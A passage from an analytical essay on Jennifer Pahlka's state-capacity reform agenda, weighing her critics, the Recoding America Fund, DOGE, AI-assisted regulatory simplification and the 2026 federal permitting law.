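In "The Abundance Doctrine", an essay quoted in the Revolving Door Project's *Key Quotations from Critical Reviews of Abundance* (2025), Mike Konczal objects that liberals turned to administrative procedure in response to courts and a conservative ideology hostile to public administration. If he is right, procedure protects agencies in court, and an agency that drops it while the courts stay hostile will lose more cases.

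Pahlka wants courts to decide less and agencies to decide more. In March 2025, as a new administration was testing the limits of its power, Tyler Cowen asked her on Conversations with Tyler where authority should go. She said the country had put "far too much into the judiciary" and that agencies should make more of those decisions. The Federal Trade Commission's noncompete rule lends some support to both Pahlka and her critics. The commission spent about five years on it, from a petition in 2019 to a 570-page rule in 2024, but this long process didn't protect the rule in court, and a federal judge in Texas struck it down within months. However, the judge also held that the commission had no legal authority to issue such a rule, and streamlining the process would not have changed that.

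Presidential abuse of power is a harder problem for Pahlka. In *The Next Progressive State*, the legal scholar Rahman (2025) accepts that many internal government processes are out of date. But he argues that checks on the executive heavily restrict policies that help ordinary people and barely restrain surveillance, immigration enforcement and prisons, so a progressive state needs more power in the first area and less in the second. Mechanick (2026) reaches much the same view from the abundance side in *The False Choice Between Creating Abundance and Constraining Autocracy*, an essay that Pahlka's think tank republished. He says the right procedures already exist but in the wrong places. For example, a coalition of "Kennedys and Kochs" held up offshore wind farms for more than a decade with lawsuits over trivial procedural violations.

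Governments can act quickly for very different purposes. Governor Shapiro used emergency powers to reopen a Pennsylvania highway in 12 days. Vaheesan and Callaci note that Florida's governor also used them, improperly in their view, to put up an immigration detention centre in the Everglades within days.

Pahlka told Moynihan that she doesn't want "no process", and that DOGE ignored process and law, leaving the unproductive procedures in place. Rules do little against an executive willing to break them, but Rahman notes that the administration has lost repeatedly in the district courts, and plaintiffs can win there only if a law gives them grounds to sue. A claim that an agency skipped a required step before closing a programme is a procedural claim, like the ones that delay wind farms. Pahlka and Greenway want to separate frivolous suits from substantive ones but give no test that would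 tell these two kinds of claim apart. Their three questions also apply only to existing procedures, so they can't show where one is missing.

The UnPopulist's *No, We Do Not Need a ‘Good’ DOGE* proposes that Congress give agencies more flexibility in return for more transparency and accountability. It acknowledges that a polarised country might end up with an emboldened executive instead. The bargain seems broadly right, but the hard part is choosing which checks to loosen.

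### Too few people or too many rules

Vaheesan and Callaci also argue that the American state suffers more from too little capacity than from too many constraints. The federal government had fewer employees relative to the population in January 2025 than in January 1993. They would speed up permitting by hiring enough trained staff, and they blame the troubles of California's high-speed railway mainly on inadequate funding and inexperience. The Roosevelt Institute's *Building the Government We Need* (2024) likewise stresses that a state has to build capacity and that announcing goals does not create it.

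The critics' strongest evidence concerns environmental review. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated in 2014 that 95 percent of actions under NEPA qualified for an exclusion and only 1 percent needed a full impact statement. Pahlka and Greenway's figures of four years and 600 pages are compatible with this estimate because they describe only that 1 percent. The dispute is about which projects need full statements, and neither side's figures show whether they are mostly the large ones that abundance advocates care about. If they are, the sliver of actions affected could still be a serious obstacle, because a count of actions gives a small repair the same weight as a transmission line.

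Pahlka and her critics disagree less about staffing than it seems. Liscow's finding that states with more transport staff tend to build highways for less supports Vaheesan and Callaci's position at least as well as Pahlka's. She and Greenway use it to argue for in-house expertise, because the consultants who fill in for missing staff often lack continuity and context. At a Harvard panel that Geyiktepe wrote up, Pahlka described an official who built a simple website in about an hour after a vendor had proposed charging $8 million for it. In a reply to critics, the Niskanen Center blames both a failure to hire enough civil servants and the procedural limits on those already employed.

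The remaining disagreement is over whether to add staff or simplify rules first. Pahlka expects compliance work to take up new employees' time unless the rules shrink too. One team member told her and Greenway that six people were trying to deliver a product while some sixty told them what they couldn't do. She is equally critical of cutting staff before simplifying the rules. *What DOGE Didn't Do*, an essay from her newsletter, describes an earlier Congress that did this before agencies had simplified hiring and purchasing, and calls it eating dessert first. Liscow's correlation doesn't settle which should come first, because it doesn't show whether the states with more staff also had simpler rules.

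### Whether the state should do the job at all

The newest objection comes from writers who favor markets more than Vaheesan and Callaci do. In *Governance Beyond State Capacity*, Chamlee-Wright and Matzko (2026) argue that a bigger or better state should be one option among several, a point they call a friendly addition. Their example is an earthquake in Venezuela in June 2026. Governments had run almost all earthquake detection for decades, but Google's Android system, which detects tremors through the motion sensors in people's phones, warned 11.4 million Venezuelans about two minutes beforehand.

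Pahlka and Greenway have a partial answer. They think the debate over whether to outsource or do everything in-house is too crude, and they ask which skills a government needs to outsource well. That addresses the use of contractors, but not whether some services need government at all. Still, most of Pahlka's cases leave little room for a private alternative, since only the state can clear a criminal record or decide who qualifies for unemployment insurance.

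Chamlee-Wright and Matzko's other example is closer to Pahlka's concerns. Maine's lobstering families had long prevented overfishing among themselves through custom and by shaming those who broke it. By their account, when federal regulators capped the number of traps in the 1990s, the old restraint collapsed and each captain fished up to the limit. After several bad years, a co-management law restored local control. Even in this case, someone in government had to notice that the rule was failing and change it. Doing that quickly is most of what Pahlka and Greenway mean by closing the loop.

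## How is Pahlka building a coalition for state capacity, and how far has it got?

Most of what Pahlka wants requires legislatures to act, and few legislators will devote a session to hiring rules unless somebody presses them to. At Georgetown University in 2025, Moynihan asked her what lessons she drew from a decade of civic tech. She said the movement should have been more ideologically diverse, and warned that people might not like that answer. Her listeners belonged to a community that DOGE had largely driven out of the federal government. But she had found that many Republicans "totally got it" when the subject was the hoops people jump through to get food stamps.

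She also sees an opportunity in Congress, though more among the staff than the members, who she thinks have too many incentives to be outraged when an agency performs badly.

### Taking the case to the right and to technologists

In September 2024 Pahlka shared a panel at the Bottlenecks Conference in San Francisco with Sam Hammond, an economist at the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation. The panel, recorded in Statecraft's *How to Build State Capacity* (2024), covered whether the left and right disagree about state capacity at all, whether AI will make the debate obsolete, and Schedule F, Trump's plan to remove job protections from federal employees in policy roles.

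In a Statecraft interview quoted by the blog From the New World, Pahlka calls Schedule F "dangerous" because civil service protections matter, but she also finds the status quo "intolerable" and wants both hiring and firing to be easier. The blogger calls this a circuitous rejection. She usually responds to conservatives this way, accepting their complaint about government but disputing their remedy.

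In October 2025, Pahlka moderated one panel and spoke on another at a Hoover Institution workshop at Stanford. According to the Hoover Institution's *Decadence or Renewal?* (2025), the other speakers included Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office for the Trump administration, and David Chiu, San Francisco's city attorney.

That month she also gave a keynote at the Progress Conference in Berkeley, to an audience that included many startup founders and investors. According to Roots of Progress, which runs the conference, she argued that technological and economic progress increasingly depends on working government institutions, and that a "state capacity deficit" is holding back American competitiveness. She told the audience about finding an intruder in her home. She had to call the Oakland police several times before they answered, and officers arrived two days later. The story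 is a memorable example of a government failing at a basic task, but the cause could have been a shortage of officers rather than procedure.

The political analyst Ruy Teixeira found the Berkeley crowd more politically mixed than abundance advocates usually are, with many libertarians and people on the right who had a low opinion of Democrats. Pahlka talked about innovation in Berkeley, whereas at Georgetown she had talked about people on low incomes. Both arguments support the same reforms, which makes a coalition possible, but the two audiences would want a more capable government to do quite different things.

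### The Recoding America Fund

A few days after the Berkeley keynote, Pahlka and her colleagues launched the Recoding America Fund, with a target of $120 million over six years. Kumar Garg of Renaissance Philanthropy, an organisation that designs philanthropic funds, had told her that her ideas needed funding. Anne Healy, a former economist at the US Agency for International Development, is the fund's chief executive, and Pahlka sits on the board.

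The Fund's four aims closely match the priorities she had set out with Greenway: the right people, the right work, technology that suits its purpose, and a test-and-learn approach, in which officials carry out policy in small steps and adjust as results come in. The Fund mostly gives grants to organisations that help governments pursue these aims, and also supports some states directly.

FedScoop's *new venture aims war chest at government efficacy* names Arnold Ventures, Alta Futures and the Packard Foundation as early backers of the Fund. In 2026 Pahlka said in ChinaTalk's *State Capacity for the AI Era* that it had just under $40 million, about a third of its target, and would raise the rest over the next couple of years. She wants the full six years of funding because a coalition can't plan with only one year's money. Healy says the term is also fixed to show that "we're not here to build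 an empire".

Even the full $120 million would be only $20 million a year, spread across federal and state government. Healy is betting that small, flexible grants can lead to much larger changes. In an early example, the Fund joined the Center for Civic Futures, another nonprofit, in a $10 million round of grants for state benefits systems, StateScoop reports. The grants are meant to change how states deal with their technology vendors.

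In North Carolina, the more interesting case, the legislature decided that the state's civil service system was no longer fit for purpose and asked the state's human resources director to propose a complete replacement. The Fund has supplied fellows to help develop the proposal. Pahlka thinks the federal government has had no meaningful civil service reform since 1947, so she sees a willing state as the place to practise until there is a chance to reform the federal system. However, the legislature started the process, and the replacement was still a proposal when Pahlka described it. If it becomes law, the useful measures of its success will be how long the state takes to fill a job and whether managers think the new employees can do the work.

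Michael Leahy, Maryland's former chief information officer, welcomed the Fund but told FedScoop he wanted to hear more about which problems it would tackle. He said people disagree about what "right" means in phrases like "the right people" and "the right work". Asked for specifics, Robert Gordon, who leads the Fund's state programme, said "judge us by our work" and added that it was only the second week. That was reasonable at the time, but a year on, the North Carolina proposal and the benefits grants are only a start, and neither has yet produced a result the public would notice.

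### What to keep from DOGE

DOGE brought more attention to government reform than civic tech ever had, and Pahlka and Moynihan disagree about how to use it. Pahlka fears that, because DOGE ignored procedure without removing it, its opponents will wrongly assume it dismantled the government and will rebuild what was there before. She thinks the necessary dismantling hasn't happened yet, though she quickly replaced "dismantling" with "rethinking" and "rightsizing".

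Pahlka would keep DOGE's ambition and speed but use them with much more responsibility and empathy. She thinks the worst response to DOGE's recklessness would be to conclude that reformers should be cautious and slow.

Moynihan wanted reformers to draw "a sharp, sharp contrast" with DOGE, because people pay attention to conflict. He said more people heard of the US Digital Service and 18F, a technology team that worked across federal agencies, when DOGE destroyed them than at any time before. He called DOGE a "smash and grab" and said reformers come to serve and know how to build, while DOGE came to take and only knew how to break.

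Pahlka largely agreed, but asked what reformers would contrast themselves with if DOGE were gone in three months. Roots of Progress later included an interview with her, titled "The DOGE days are over. Now what?", in the material it gathered around the Berkeley conference.

Moynihan himself struggled to imagine a progressive equivalent of DOGE. He said DOGE could be bold because it had a president who didn't care about the niceties of governing and the richest man in the world, who owned a social media platform. This was harder for Pahlka to answer. She replied that Democrats should treat the loss of residents from the states they run as a crisis, which gives them a reason to be bold but not the power that DOGE had.

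The Fund has followed her approach more than his. FedScoop noted at the launch that the Fund had not criticised DOGE, and Pahlka credited DOGE in her announcement with "moving the Overton window", the range of ideas that politicians can safely support. A campaign against DOGE would probably have won more attention on the left but lost some Republican support. Her choice seems sensible given that the North Carolina legislature that asked for the reform was led by Republicans.

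### New Jersey's 7,119 pages and the limits of AI

Pahlka's favourite example of what AI could change is New Jersey's 7,119 pages of unemployment insurance regulations. Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, guessed that people would need tens of thousands of hours to map and simplify them. Pahlka said tools that could make this much easier had arrived just as officials were starting to see that nobody can run a programme under so many rules. Such rules do the most harm when claims surge, as they did in California in 2020.

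Pahlka told Schneider that AI "can rewrite the law, but it cannot get that law passed." But she doesn't think reformers have properly tested the will of politicians to simplify, because nobody has shown them what a simpler programme would look like. She said it would take more than 20 pages but far fewer than 7,000. AI could help by making a complete draft easy enough to produce before anyone has agreed to it, so that legislators would have a specific proposal to accept or reject.

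Schneider thought a state could fix about 80 percent of the dysfunction before reaching real ideological disagreements. Pahlka liked the number but wouldn't give one of her own. She questioned how much effort states put into verifying why each claimant left their last job, which might do little to get people back to work. An AI model could help estimate that effect, but it couldn't decide whether someone who quit should be paid, and many voters would say the check exists to keep people who quit from being paid.

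The deeper obstacle, as Pahlka recognises, is that legislators often write detailed rules because they can agree on the rules but not on the goal. One may want a health programme to keep people out of emergency rooms, while another wants it to save money. A short law that states its goal would force them to argue about that goal, which detailed rules let them avoid. Her coalition has the same problem. It is broad partly because its members haven't had to agree on what government is for.

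She also worries that governments will restrict AI before they understand it. In her Senate testimony, *Harnessing AI to Improve Government Services and Customer Experience* (2024), she said that good results would not depend mainly on how much government constrained AI's use. She developed the point later that year in *AI meets the cascade of rigidity* (2024), which applies her account of how rules harden inside agencies. She argued that a safeguard that looks reasonable on paper becomes a barrier no one can get past in an overworked agency afraid of mistakes. She and Dan Ho, a Stanford law professor, made the same argument to the White House budget office when it was drafting AI guidance under Biden.

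Her current example is a New York law that, as she describes it, forbids changing a public servant's job because of AI. She understands the reasoning but thinks the law could badly widen the gap between public and private services. She hopes New York will reconsider if neighbouring states do better without such a law.

How convincing this argument is depends on what the AI does. A tool that drafts simpler regulations carries limited risk, because people must still read and enact the draft. A tool that decides claims is riskier. In Pahlka's own best example, California's fraud checks delayed honest claimants and let criminals through. Safeguards against such errors might be worth some delay, so her argument works best against rules that treat both uses alike.

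Old contracts could also keep governments from benefiting from cheaper software. Pahlka told Schneider that software now costs far less to write, but most agencies still have contracts that don't reflect this. She expects it will take decades for government to pay less, and thinks it may pay more at first.

### Do donors and conservatives steer the movement?

Some critics call abundance "astroturf", meaning a campaign that wealthy backers have made to look like a popular movement. Alex Trembath of the Breakthrough Institute, who helped organise the first two annual Abundance conferences in Washington, rejects this. "We were not herded and orchestrated: we found each other," Trembath (2025) told the second conference, which drew over 600 people, fifteen co-hosts and nine sponsoring organisations. He may well be right about how they met, but the movement's members could still come to depend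 on the same donors.

The guest lists support a milder version of the charge. Breakthrough Institute's *Abundance 2024* (2024) names only policy organisations as co-hosts of the invitation-only event. They include the Niskanen Center and the Federation of American Scientists, and Pahlka is a fellow at both. The movement is made up of professionals with foundation money and has no mass membership to act as a check on what its funders want.

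Pahlka published *Recoding America* two years before the Fund existed, and the Fund's aims match the book's, which counts against the idea that donors set her views. The Packard Foundation's grant record, *Digital Harbor Foundation Inc*, lists $650,000 for the Fund in 2025, less than 2 percent of what Pahlka later said it had raised. Donors could more easily influence which of her ideas get money. She worries that the new technology companies calling for reform will try to capture government in their turn, and a fund that supports better purchasing will have to deal with them.

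Pahlka's alliances with conservatives have not stopped her from opposing Republican policy. She told ChinaTalk that Medicaid work requirements, which make people prove they are working to keep their public health insurance, are "deliberately designed to make the system operate poorly", and that voters will have to reject them. The Fund is more careful. Its advisers include Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI, and Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on it. Healy and her policy director, Lauren Lombardo, have different political ideologies, according to the Harvard Kennedy School. If allies on the right are influencing the Fund, it will probably show in the subjects the Fund avoids, such as DOGE.

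Civil service reform is the riskiest issue for the alliance. Pahlka wants managers to be able to dismiss people who can't do the job, but an administration could use the same power to dismiss people for their politics. She says mass turnover with every new president and "a culture of fear" would be a very bad outcome. Members of a bipartisan coalition can agree that firing is too hard and still disagree about how to prevent that outcome.

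### The 2026 election and the permitting law

Weigel (2026), in *Is ‘abundance’ really dead?*, found that by October 2026 the movement had met "a wall of progressive resistance", although some Democrats still embraced its ideas. Just before the midterms, Johnson (2026), in *Abundance Already Shaped the Midterms*, claimed that a remarkable number of Democratic candidates had chosen its message. Her evidence is uneven. Josh Shapiro ran an advertisement in which a local Republican praised him for speeding up permits, and Zohran Mamdani, New York's mayor, campaigned for ballot measures to build housing faster. But Roy Cooper's wish for North Carolinians "to live lives of abundance" is too general to show the movement's influence.

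The Democrats then won heavily. Christian Britschgi, who writes about housing for the libertarian magazine Reason, thought this was bad for abundance, which had appealed to Democrats as a way out of defeat. In *Death of the abundance agenda?* (2026), he points out that voters worried about the cost of living elected Democrats but rejected "abundance-coded" ballot measures. He supports much of the policy but thinks it does little to win the next election.

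His argument applies less to Pahlka's part of the agenda, because she advises governors to rebuild capacity without campaigning on it, but it does weaken her warning that Democrats must govern better or lose. Britschgi also notes that government corruption was the only issue that motivated voters more than the cost of living. That finding fits Moynihan's line about people who serve and people who grab better than it fits any message about procedure.

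A month later, on 3 December 2026, the movement got a major law when Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. It had passed the Senate by 62 to 33 and the House by 249 to 176, and Republicans alone could not have supplied either total. According to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026), opponents of a project now have 150 days to challenge its environmental review, and only those who commented during the public comment period can sue. A court that finds a flaw can send the review back to the agency but can no longer cancel the project's approval.

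Regunberg (2026) argues in *The Abundance Movement Shows Its True Colors* that the law exposes abundance as a right-wing enterprise. He says it will gut the Clean Water Act and the Endangered Species Act, among others, and quotes the White House chief of staff, Stephen Miller, calling it "the biggest domestic policy victory in generations". Miller's approval shows that the right got something it wanted, but unions and the clean energy industry also backed the law. CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law* (2026) reports that environmental and tribal groups opposed them. Tribes object to the bill because it strips out requirements to consult them (Huntington, 2026, *Affordability and jobs act passes Senate*), which is a more specific complaint than Regunberg's and harder to dismiss.

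The movement can claim some credit for the law, since Inclusive Abundance, an advocacy group that co-hosted the first Abundance conference, had campaigned for permitting reform. Pahlka's connection is much looser. She has long argued that courts decide too much, and the law moves power from judges to agencies, but lawsuits over permits are not among her Fund's four aims. The money raised, the benefits grants and the fellows in North Carolina can be traced to her directly, but they are smaller results.

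Her work may matter more to how federal agencies carry out the new law. They have until 1 June 2027 to rewrite their procedures under it. If she is right that rules become more rigid as they pass down through the bureaucracy, officials could still turn a law meant to speed up building into another set of long checklists.
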